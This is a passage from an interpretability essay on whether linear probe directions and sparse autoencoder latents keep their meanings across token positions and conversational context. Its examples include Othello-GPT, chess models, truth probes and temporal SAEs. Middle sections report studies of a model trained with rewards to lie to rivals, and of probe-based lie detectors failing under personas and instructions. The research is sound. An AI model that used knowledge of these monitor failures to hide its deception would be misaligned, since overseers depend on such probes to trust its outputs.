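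Without intervention, the model made an average of 2.72 errors per case, because it was still predicting moves for the original board. Adding the relative direction reduced this to 0.10. An earlier method from Li and colleagues, which repeatedly adjusts the activations until a non-linear probe's output matches the target board, reduced it to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

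These figures suggest that the directions have the same effect on both players' turns, although the averages combine the two. If adding "mine" had worked only on black's turns, and those were half of the cases, the average would have been about 1.4 errors.

### Stable under one label, reversed under another

Whether Othello-GPT shows positional polysemanticity depends on how we label the discs. It clearly does if we label them black and white, because the same reading along the direction indicates a black disc at odd positions and a white one at even positions. The direction passes both tests if we use "mine" and "yours" instead. Nanda and colleagues cite the choice of black and white as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

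Relabelling an unstable direction is convincing if later components can use the direction without combining it with position. For example, a neuron that detects "yours" on D4 and "mine" on E4 doesn't need information about whose turn it is. In Othello-GPT, the success of simple vector addition is decent evidence that later components can use the direction this way. The invented name-and-code direction does not meet this condition even if it is relabelled as a single property, "a name early on or code later on", because a component that uses it also needs a position signal.

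The colour reading probably depends on position, but it might depend on whose turn it is. Othello players alternate, so one player nearly always has the odd positions and the other the even ones. But a player with no legal move has to pass, and none of the model's 60 tokens represents a pass, so the players swap odd and even positions afterwards. Probing the positions after a pass separately would show whether the code follows the move number or the turn. If it follows the turn, the colour reading is contextual rather than positional, because it depends on what happened earlier in the game.

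### Chess models

The evidence from chess that this arrangement is general is more mixed. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human games, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Linear probes with relative labels identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. However, Karvonen trained separate probes for white's moves and black's, so within each set "mine" always refers to the same colour. The high accuracy therefore can't show that the model uses relative labels rather than absolute ones.

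*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of a relative code, using sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of model. One latent is active for a knight on e2 when black is to move and for a knight on e7 when white is to move. The paper suggests that this latent represents an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. Under that label, the latent's meaning stays constant even though the knight's colour and square change with the turn.

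These models treat each character of the text as a token, and only some characters encode the board state. At the "f" in "Nf3", the move is incomplete, so the board state is unclear. Linear probes also recover little board information from certain other characters. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measured the board state at full stops, which come just before white's moves. If a probe works at the full stop but fails at the "f", the cause is where the board state was measured, not a change in meaning.

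Position can also make a chess probe look better than it is. Most pieces are still on their starting squares early in a game, so a character's position in the text is enough to reconstruct much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues tested latents from the first layer, which contains very little board information. These latents scored 0.52 out of 1 on board reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares counted, and 0.01 when they didn't.

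*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) shows that absolute colour isn't always hard to read. Its linear probes labelled chess pieces as white or black regardless of whose turn it was. In models trained only to predict moves, the probes classified between 82% and 97% of squares correctly, or between 56% and 93% excluding empty squares that the probe also called empty. This is compatible with the product derivation, which applies only when a model hasn't already computed the colour. Colour is also easier to compute in chess than in Othello because pieces never change sides, so a piece still belongs to whoever moved it to its current square. A floor like Garg's would therefore probably be high for chess.

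The absolute probes seem to do worse on the effect test, although Balogh and Jelasity tested this only indirectly. In every model, the small change to the last layer's activations that would most improve the probe was almost perpendicular to the one that would most improve the move prediction. They also played moves chosen to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible, and looked at the illegal moves the models then made. If the models had relied on the probe's board, most of those illegal moves should have been legal on that board. In models trained on at least eight million games, at most 19% were.

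These probes used only the last layer, and the model may already have used its representation of the board by then. Karvonen deleted pieces from an eight-layer model's representation of the board by editing one layer at a time. After edits to the fifth layer, which worked best, 85.5% of the model's next moves were legal on the changed board, compared with 42.5% after edits to the last layer and 41% without an edit. The absolute directions might therefore have a larger effect earlier in the network.

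### Tensor products of fillers and roles

Othello-GPT combines a disc's colour with the turn. Many other facts also have two parts, such as which word is the subject of a sentence or which number comes first in a list. A tensor product representation is a standard way to store such pairs in a vector. It assigns a vector to each filler (the content) and each role (the place the content occupies), multiplies every coordinate of the filler's vector by every coordinate of its role's vector, and adds the resulting tables of numbers for all the pairs.

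For example, take a list of two names, Mary and then John, with these invented vectors:

Mary = (1, 2), John = (3, 1), first = (1, 0), second = (1, 1)

The product of Mary and "first" is a table with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). The product of John and "second" has rows (3, 3) and (1, 1). Their sum, which represents the whole list, has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). If John came first, the rows would be (4, 1) and (3, 2), so the representation preserves order. Adding the two name vectors would give (4, 3) in either order.

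We can find out who is first by taking the dot product of each row with a vector that gives 1 with "first" and 0 with "second". The vector (1, −1) does this. Its dot products with the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) are 1 and 2, which make up Mary's vector, (1, 2). The vector (0, 1) recovers John's vector, (3, 1), in the same way. This operation is called unbinding. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) points out that it is linear, so an ordinary linear probe for "which name is first?" can carry it out.

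A probe for "Mary" in any place is less reliable. The directions for Mary in first place and Mary in second place differ, and the cosine between them equals the cosine between the two role vectors, which is 0.71 here. If the role vectors were perpendicular, a probe along the first-place direction would output zero for Mary in second place. The vector for Mary itself would be the same in both places, and the probe would fail only because it had learned the filler and the role together.

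Othello-GPT's colour code is the simplest case. The filler is the colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, and the role is the turn p, a single number. Their product, c·p, is the m from the earlier derivation. A role with one coordinate can reverse the filler's sign but can't move the filler to a new direction.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, applied the idea to the whole Othello board, with the 64 squares as roles and "mine", "yours" and "empty" as fillers. An ordinary linear probe needs 192 directions for this. Their probe built all of them from 64 square vectors and three filler vectors, and reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. A generic compression of the linear probe to about the same size reached only 85%. The square vectors also reflected the board's layout, as about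 60% of the vectors' nearest neighbours represented neighbouring squares.

Edits based on this probe changed the model's move predictions about as successfully as ordinary linear edits. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg still claim only that Othello-GPT's linear directions share enough structure to be written as tensor products, not that the model itself computes them. Their labels are already relative to the player to move, so the probe doesn't have to account for whose turn it is.

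Zhang and McCoy looked for the same structure in language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and tried to reconstruct the activation at the final full stop from three pairs: actor and subject, see and verb, chef and object. The reconstructions explained over 60% of the variance in every language model they tested, and over 90% in models built for sentence embeddings. But the subject is always the second word of these sentences and the object is always the sixth, so the experiment can't distinguish a role like "subject" from one like "second word".

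### "The second name in the sentence"

Roles such as "second word" would be useful to a language model because a token's position doesn't reliably indicate which word it belongs to. A common name may be one token and a rare one three, so the second word of a sentence can end at many different token positions. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda proposes that models develop emergent positional embeddings, which represent a token as, for example, part of the fourth word of a sentence or the third sentence of a paragraph.

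In a quick experiment on GPT-2 small, Nanda placed seven random words, each one to three tokens long, after a fixed opening. A linear probe on the last token of each word predicted the word's place among the seven clearly better than token position alone would allow. Even among tokens at the same position, its predictions favoured the correct place. The probe was less accurate for later words.

This is weak evidence, as Nanda acknowledges. GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word, so the last token of a one-token word starts with a space and the last token of a longer word doesn't. If the fourth token after the opening starts with a space, it is more likely to end a later word, because at least one word so far is short. The probe could use this pattern even if the model doesn't count words. Nanda also didn't test whether the model uses the probe's directions.

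Patching provides a more direct test. Researchers have studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Part of the circuit signals whether the correct name is the first or the second. This signal could have encoded a token position, such as "token 4". If so, copying it from a prompt whose second name is at token 4 into one whose second name is at token 9 should direct the model to the wrong word. Nanda reports, crediting the interpretability researcher Alexandre Variengien, that the heads convey the same information in both kinds of prompt and that it can be patched between them. The report is second-hand and gives no figures. If it is right, the label "second name" fits both prompts, but someone who studied only the first and labelled the signal "token 4" would conclude that its meaning changes in the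 second.

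## When earlier text changes what a direction says

The direction that a probe identifies as "black disc" in Othello-GPT reverses its meaning with every move. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar reversal in a chat model. A direction that separated true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation had the two swapped by the end. This could be contextual polysemanticity, since the reversal depends on the content of the earlier text, or the direction may never have represented truth.

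### Reading truth in mid-conversation

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. Lampinen and colleagues prepared sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, have answers that no conversation should change. Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

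They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at that word. This provides a reading for both answers, including the one the model would not have chosen. A logistic regression (here, a linear probe with a positive score for "factual" and a negative one for "non-factual") then learned from the generic questions to tell the two kinds of answer apart. If φ(q, a) is its score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the correct and incorrect answers, then

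margin = [φ(q₁, a₁⁺) − φ(q₁, a₁⁻)] + [φ(q₂, a₂⁺) − φ(q₂, a₂⁻)] + …

The margin is positive if correct answers score higher on balance, and negative if incorrect ones do.

Suppose the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the incorrect one scores −2, which contributes 5 to the margin. If a long conversation adds 4 to every score, the answers score 7 and 2, and the contribution is still 5. This kind of additive drift can ruin a probe with a fixed threshold, but it doesn't change the margin. A general preference for the word "Yes" also cancels out, because "Yes" is wrong as often as it is right. Only an effect that differs between correct and incorrect answers can make the margin negative.

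Lampinen and colleagues trained the first probe on questions with no earlier text, then tested it after a short prompt that announced "opposite day" and gave two examples of false answers. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethical answers, found in the same way, also reversed.

They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one because developers train chat models to be honest. So they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and still labelled the answers according to the facts, so that the new probe had to score true answers highly even when the instructions called for false ones. The conversation results below come from this new probe.

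### Reversals on the topic under discussion

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, which comes from an earlier paper, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras (supposed energy centres in the body) and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin had become negative for questions about that conversation's topic but had stayed roughly the same for generic questions.

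Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every question about chakras wrong but still got 95% of general facts right. The consciousness figures are harder to interpret because they are based on the assumption that the model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. Lampinen and colleagues added the chakra conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

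The reversal didn't depend on who had written the conversation. When Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness, the readings changed in a similar way. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the model criticizes its earlier replies. The added exchange undid much of the shift, but the margin did not become positive again.

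Stories had much less effect than the conversations. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the readings on its topic. A story about a language model called Gemma becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect.

The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. This might be an effect of size, or the smallest model may make less use of long texts. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, also showed the opposite-day reversal. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test Qwen on the conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without any earlier text.

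Finding the direction with Contrast-Consistent Search didn't help. This method looks for a direction that gives consistent readings for "yes" and "no" without using labels. Its directions were also often at or below chance on the topic questions after a conversation, and some failed on the generic questions too.

### The steering experiment

Steering at the answer token cannot change the answer, because the text already contains it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore steered with a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer to a generic question is "yes" or "no". With no earlier text, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to both the consciousness and the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no". After the consciousness conversation, the effect was similar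 to that with no earlier text.

The effect of a yes/no direction therefore reversed in one conversation out of two. This change of sign is the most serious way to fail the effect test. But the readings that reversed came from a different direction, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal test of that one.

The yes/no direction may have kept its meaning. If it stands for "the true answer is yes", a model giving false answers on the topic might respond to the push by saying "no" more firmly, as it would on opposite day. This is a guess, but it would explain why the effect reversed only in the conversation after which Gemma got every question wrong.

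There is also evidence that such reversals aren't typical. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes steering Llama 3 8B by adding the difference between its average activations for true and false statements. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after misleading false sentences.

### A new meaning or a wrong label

The chakra readings have two main explanations. Either the direction meant "true" at first and something else later, or it always meant something like "the right answer for the role being played" and the researchers mislabeled it. In a short factual exchange with an honest assistant, both labels fit the same answers.

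The generic questions are strong evidence for the role explanation. If the direction had switched from "true" to "false" during the conversation, the answer about sound in a vacuum should have reversed too, but it didn't. A changed meaning could explain this only if the direction meant "true" for physics and "false" for chakras after the same text and at the same token position. The role explanation fits both answers, because a spiritual teacher who is wrong about chakras can still be right about sound.

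The argument between two copies also suggests that the direction keeps one meaning. The label "what this speaker maintains" fits every message, whereas a changing meaning would have to change back at each reply. The weak effect of stories fits too, since a model that tells a story isn't claiming that its events happened. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-playing over a change in what the model "believes". The success of replayed conversations is equally compatible with a constant meaning and a changing one.

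The opposite-day training is the main difficulty for the role explanation, because it should have stopped the probe from relying on "the answer the instructions call for", yet the readings still reversed. The evidence is still consistent with a more specific label, "what the current speaker takes to be true". The chakra conversation separated truth from the speaker's belief, but the training examples never did, because a person playing opposite day still knows that the sun is larger than the Earth.

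One result fits neither explanation well. After Gemma criticized its own replies, the margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that self-criticism might lower the model's confidence in later answers.

I expect a relabelled direction to hold up better than the original one, but nobody has shown that the rest of the network uses it that way. The evidence also covers only a few concepts, and only a few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions. Asking these questions may itself change which role the model plays.

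A decisive experiment would independently vary whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it and which answer the model is told to give, over a long conversation. If a probe trained on all the combinations still separated true from false statements along one direction, the model would have kept a truth signal that the original probe missed. Steering along the original direction would then show whether that direction promotes true answers or answers that suit the role.

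### Separating truth from the answer a role requires

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) carried out part of this experiment in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Each trial assigns new letters to the two values, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing a particular output letter.

Suppose we train a probe for the secret bit only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the required answer are the same in all of these examples, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. A probe's AUROC is the fraction of comparisons between a 1 and a 0 that it ranks correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. In conversations with rivals, the true bit and the required answer are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC is a for the true bit, it must be 1 − a for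 the required answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be recovered from them. The first probe's score alone could suggest that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

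The true bit, like a disc's colour in Othello, is a product of two factors, in this case the required answer and the listener's role. No linear probe can compute the bit from those two factors alone, so the activations must contain further information about it, which may be just a copy of the number in the prompt. The better probe also had twice as many training examples. These included labelled lies, which someone monitoring an undetected liar wouldn't have.

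A variant with Llama-3.1-8B shows that a probe can classify the ally conversations perfectly and still fail on the rival ones. Two probes, one trained on the prompt under test and the other on a reference prompt, both classified every ally example correctly. On the same rival conversations, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had 0.986.

The direction from the mixed training set passes the reading test for truth in this game, but the better reading didn't give better control. Pushing the lying Gemma model along this direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000 at the layers and strengths tested.

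von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied something closer to the chakra conversation. They gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested probes from earlier research. Normally the true answers in such a test come from the default assistant and the false ones from the persona, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the persona prompt. von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of one probe, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Another probe, which reads the model's reply to the question of whether it has just lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

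Further tests suggest that more of these probes fail when the truth conflicts with an instruction than when it conflicts with a character's belief. In one test, the model has to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is true but disobedient, with "[11]", which is false but obedient. Nearly every earlier probe scored below chance. In another, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but is free to give either that answer or the correct one. Several earlier probes scored at or near 1.000, though others did much worse.

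von Klinski and colleagues' own probe learned from ordinary and negated facts, plus questions on which the instructions demanded the false answer. It scored at least 0.900 on the persona data in all three models, whether or not both answers followed the same prompt. This is puzzling, because Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples have much the same purpose, yet their probe reversed. The new probe reads the token that ends the model's turn instead of the word "Yes" or "No", and the persona tests contain only a single exchange. Running it through the chakra conversation would be an obvious next step. If its readings stayed correct, the original label was probably wrong. If they reversed, a long conversation must do something that a one-line persona prompt doesn't.

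Role-playing doesn't always reverse a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods the figure would have believed with ones the figure would have rejected. With a persona prompt, the model always identified itself as the character, but the believed falsehoods scored only slightly closer to truths than the rejected ones did.

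Training the model on 300 of a character's answers raised the score of believed falsehoods by just 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Harmful fine-tuning that made the model misbehave well beyond the training topic raised the scores of the most affected falsehoods by 0.28. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, though, so this differs from a direction changing within one text.

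Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction separating believed from rejected falsehoods is almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. Llama can evidently represent what a character would believe separately from what is true. A probe at the word "Yes" might pick up both, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues probed complete statements. They mostly placed these statements in the user's turn, but placing them in the model's turn made little difference.

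### Smaller shifts, and a problem with measuring them

Context can affect a probe's truth reading without reversing it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probe readings for a sentence respond to supporting and contradicting sentences before it, as they should, but often also to text irrelevant to its truth. Moving a premise's representation along the probe's direction also influenced the reading of the conclusion, so the direction seems to have some causal role in inference.

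In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) tried to measure how far a relevant document in the prompt turns the truth direction. They told four models to support or reject a statement, with and without the document, and each time subtracted the activation for the false response from that for the true one. The two resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most alike in the middle layers. They differed more when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training.

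These angles may show how context changes the model's preparation to agree or disagree, and don't necessarily describe truth. For a true statement, the difference is "support" minus "reject", with and without the document. For a false statement, both differences have the opposite sign, so the angle between them is unchanged. Swapping every true and false label would therefore produce the same angles.

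### The BERT illusion

Labels that fail in new contexts are an old problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

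On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of text. This doesn't mean that each neuron had two or three meanings, because random directions produced convincing patterns about as often (82% of cases) as neurons did (80%). Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The most extreme sentences in any direction will then often resemble one another, whatever the direction represents.

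They distinguish these local clusters from two kinds of real direction. Moving along a global direction makes a concept more common from any starting point, while a dataset-level direction works only in the region that one collection occupies. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron in 23–30% of word–neuron pairs, but only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady rise or fall in all four collections.

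Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. That advice is harder to follow for a conversation, because the activations can leave the region where a label applies partway through the text. Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem, since each latent keeps the same direction throughout.

### Words that acquire new neighbours

Models can also reorganize how they represent words while reading. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only a long list of words, produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares, and averaged the recent activations for each word. With enough steps, plotting the averages along the two directions in which they varied most produced a map of the grid. The total squared distance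 between the averages for neighbouring words reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next steps.

Here, earlier text changes where the words fall along a direction. The direction can keep its meaning while the reading for "apple" changes, just as a thermometer's scale stays the same when the temperature changes. An experiment by Park and colleagues supports this view. They placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The usual Monday-to-Sunday ring remained in the two directions of greatest variation, and the new ring appeared in the next two.

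The cause of the reorganization is disputed. Arditi argued in March 2026 that induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of a word and copy what came next, explain the result without any map of the grid. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues responded by mixing steps from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the mix was equal, they found both layouts at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. They argue that simple copying would have produced a single blend. Pushing the model's activations along the difference between the two graphs recovered about 45% of its preference for one over the other, while random directions had almost no effect.

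Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate together. Their evidence that the layout improves with more context is weaker, because the distance measure, on which lower is better, rose from 0.785 to 0.828, a change smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.076.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the reorganization in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo-2 13B. They then tested whether the models could use the new layout for anything else. When the list of words was in the user's message, several formatting tokens separated it from the prediction, and the models often failed to name a valid next word, although the layout was just as clear. In another task, the models saw examples of a rule such as "move two squares down" and had to apply it to a new word. They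 got at most about 40% right on the 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word instead, some models got more than 75% right.

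## What sparse autoencoders assume about position

Researchers can sometimes repair a failing truth probe by training it on more kinds of context. A sparse autoencoder has no such simple fix, because it already trains on unlabeled activations from every position, and its training does not use the position of each activation.

### One token at a time

Most SAEs learn by minimizing the average, over all tokens t in the training data, of

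‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)

where xₜ is the activation, zₜ lists the strengths of the latents, and the columns of D are the latents' directions (this leaves out the constant b). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. Both terms involve a single token, and the encoder computes zₜ from xₜ alone, so reordering the tokens wouldn't change the average. Developers often do reorder them. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their standard SAEs on shuffled individual tokens, about 2,048 at a time. Every position also has equal weight in the average, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, spell out.

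Some SAEs replace the sparsity penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps exactly K latents active for each token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of K per token across a batch, so which latents stay active for a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, but not on their order.

An SAE can still learn about context, because the activation itself contains information from earlier tokens. The latents that track position in Gemma 2 2B are an example. But the sparsity objective discourages latents from staying active over many tokens. A latent for "this passage is in French" counts as 200 activations if it is active on 200 tokens, while a latent for a rare word might count as one. On tokens where the French latent barely improves the reconstruction, training will tend to switch it off, even though the passage is still in French. Someone who looks at where the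 latent is active might then think it means something more specific than "French".

### The independence assumption

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make the assumption about position explicit by treating the objective as a statement about probabilities. Suppose that each activation is Dzₜ plus Gaussian noise, and let P(z₁, …, z_T) be the prior, which is how probable a sequence of codes seems before anyone has looked at the activations. By Bayes' rule, the most probable codes are the ones that minimize the squared error minus a multiple of log P. Constants aside, this is the SAE objective if

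P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The right-hand side is a product of identical factors, one per token, so the prior treats the codes at different positions as independent draws from the same distribution. In real text, if the French latent is active at token 99, it is almost certainly active at token 100, but under this prior its activity at token 99 doesn't change the probability of this.

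Lubana and colleagues deduce that if an SAE's codes come from the same distribution at every position, then so does the number of active latents. This assumption makes no allowance for late tokens needing more latents than early ones. It holds strictly for TopK SAEs. The other types are more flexible in practice, since a BatchTopK SAE with an average of 20 active latents per token can use 10 early in a text and 30 later.

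A prior is also only a starting expectation, which the data can override. If two neighbouring activations are similar, the encoder will usually give them similar codes, even though the independent prior does not favour continuity between positions.

Luo and colleagues found a lot of continuity across tokens in standard SAEs. They took each token at which a latent was active and measured the reading along that latent's direction up to 512 tokens later. The median reading was still clearly above its usual level after 512 tokens in ordinary documents, but it returned to that level much sooner in documents assembled from unrelated sentences. They then added recently active latents to the SAE's reconstruction of each token, with one fitted weight per latent, which removed at most 0.89% of the reconstruction error. A more flexible correction might remove more, but ignoring token order seems to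 add little to a standard SAE's reconstruction error.

### When the budget is too small

Another problem is that the limit on active latents can force an SAE to use different latents for similar tokens. Suppose K is 1 and the activations for a group of similar tokens fill a small disc. A single latent can only reproduce points along a line, so an accurate SAE has to use different latents for different parts of the disc. With K equal to 2, one pair of latents could cover the whole disc.

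Lubana and colleagues prove the general version. A fixed set of K latents produces reconstructions in a flat, K-dimensional region. If the activations around some point vary in more than K dimensions, no fixed set of K latents can reconstruct all of them accurately. An SAE with low error must therefore switch to a different set somewhere nearby, so two almost identical activations can have different active latents.

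An SAE can spread one property over two latents that fire at different positions, which could easily be mistaken for a change of meaning. Suppose one latent for French stops firing halfway through a passage and another starts. A researcher following only the first would think the model had stopped representing French, even though neither latent's meaning has changed.

The theorem requires low error, which real SAEs often don't achieve. In tests by Lubana and colleagues, a BatchTopK SAE explained between 72% and 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, depending on the kind of text. An SAE that leaves this much variance unexplained can drop some of the dimensions instead of switching latents.

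### How activations change along a text

To compare these assumptions with real activations, Lubana and colleagues made three measurements on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. Their estimate is 1 divided by the average squared cosine between activations at the same position in different texts. If activations pointed equally often along k perpendicular directions, the average would be 1/k, so the estimate would be k. The estimate rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

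The second measurement was the cosine similarity between each activation and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. This similarity varied with the tokens' position in the text as well as the distance between them. It would depend only on distance if the activations' statistics were the same throughout a text.

Finally, they rebuilt each activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Sums of the previous 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of this is expected, because the weights were chosen to fit an activation that was already known. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so even 500 random directions would account for about 22% of a random vector. Still, activations clearly repeat a lot from token to token, and a standard SAE has to encode that repetition afresh each time.

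### Fixed meanings with changing statistics

These results show that the independence assumption is false. They are not evidence that any direction changes its meaning, because Lubana and colleagues derive the dimension estimate by assuming that activations are sums of fixed directions and that only the distribution of their strengths changes with position.

For example, suppose a model has 1,000 nearly perpendicular directions, each of which stands for one property, the same at every position. Exactly one direction is active at each token. Early tokens use only 100 directions, and late tokens use all 1,000 equally often. The estimated dimension will rise from about 100 to about 1,000, although no direction changes its meaning.

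The example also casts doubt on Lubana and colleagues' interpretation of the rising dimension as a sign that late activations need more concepts to explain them, and hence more latents. In the example, each activation still needs only one. Their theorem about switching depends on how many dimensions the activations occupy around a single point. Their estimate instead measures how varied the activations are across texts, which could increase even if that number did not.

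A standard SAE would probably learn a single latent for a direction whose meaning changed with position, such as the invented direction that stands for names early in a text and code later on. The encoder could tell the two meanings apart using a position signal, since each latent is computed much like the two ReLU neurons described earlier. But training has no reason to separate them, because two latents that point in the same direction reconstruct the activations no better than one. A researcher who labelled the latent from its strongest examples might see only names or only code, and would have to sort the examples by position to find the other.

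### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens can account for and a part that is new:

xₜ ≈ Dpₜ + Dnₜ

The method first uses the dictionary to convert the activations into codes. An attention layer then compares the current token's code with those of earlier tokens and averages the earlier codes, giving more weight to better matches. The result is the predictive code pₜ. The method subtracts Dpₜ from the activation and applies an ordinary SAE to the remainder, which gives the sparse novel code nₜ. The limit on active latents applies only to nₜ, so any number can be active in pₜ. In a long French passage, pₜ can therefore use earlier tokens to represent the language, while nₜ represents what the current word adds.

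The independence assumption now applies only to the novel codes. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this may be false.

On web text, the method and a BatchTopK SAE had the same reconstruction error for Gemma-2-2B, 0.139 on the paper's scale. The predictive code was much better at capturing slow changes. Each text's activations were split into slowly and quickly changing parts, and each part was scored for its similarity to each kind of code, where 1 is the maximum. The predictive code scored 0.75 for the slow part and 0.18 for the fast part, while standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 and 0.54, respectively.

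In 50 short stories with clear breaks between events, predictive codes were much more alike within an event than across events. Standard SAE codes showed little of this pattern. Predictive codes also stayed consistent on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. This is limited evidence that they capture the correct grammar, because an average over earlier tokens changes slowly by design, and a code that hardly changed within a sentence would look consistent whether or not it reflected the grammar.

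The most direct test used the task from Park and colleagues in which a model learns a grid of words from a long list of steps, here with nine words. The predictive code reproduced the layout clearly, and the other codes did so only partly. The representation of the last word was then replaced with that of another word, to see if the model would predict the new word's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine words with the predictive code, and no other code could edit the predictions. The success rate is modest, but it suggests that the model uses some of what the predictive code contains.

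The method has several drawbacks. The predictive code isn't sparse, which makes its individual latents hard to interpret. Training on Llama was often unstable until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. Before the switch, the novel code would suddenly dominate and make the predictive code useless. The novel code also dominated in a deeper layer of Llama, about four fifths of the way through the network. Lubana and colleagues suggest that models have discarded some context by that depth, in which case standard SAEs might suit deep layers better than middle ones.

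### Temporal SAEs

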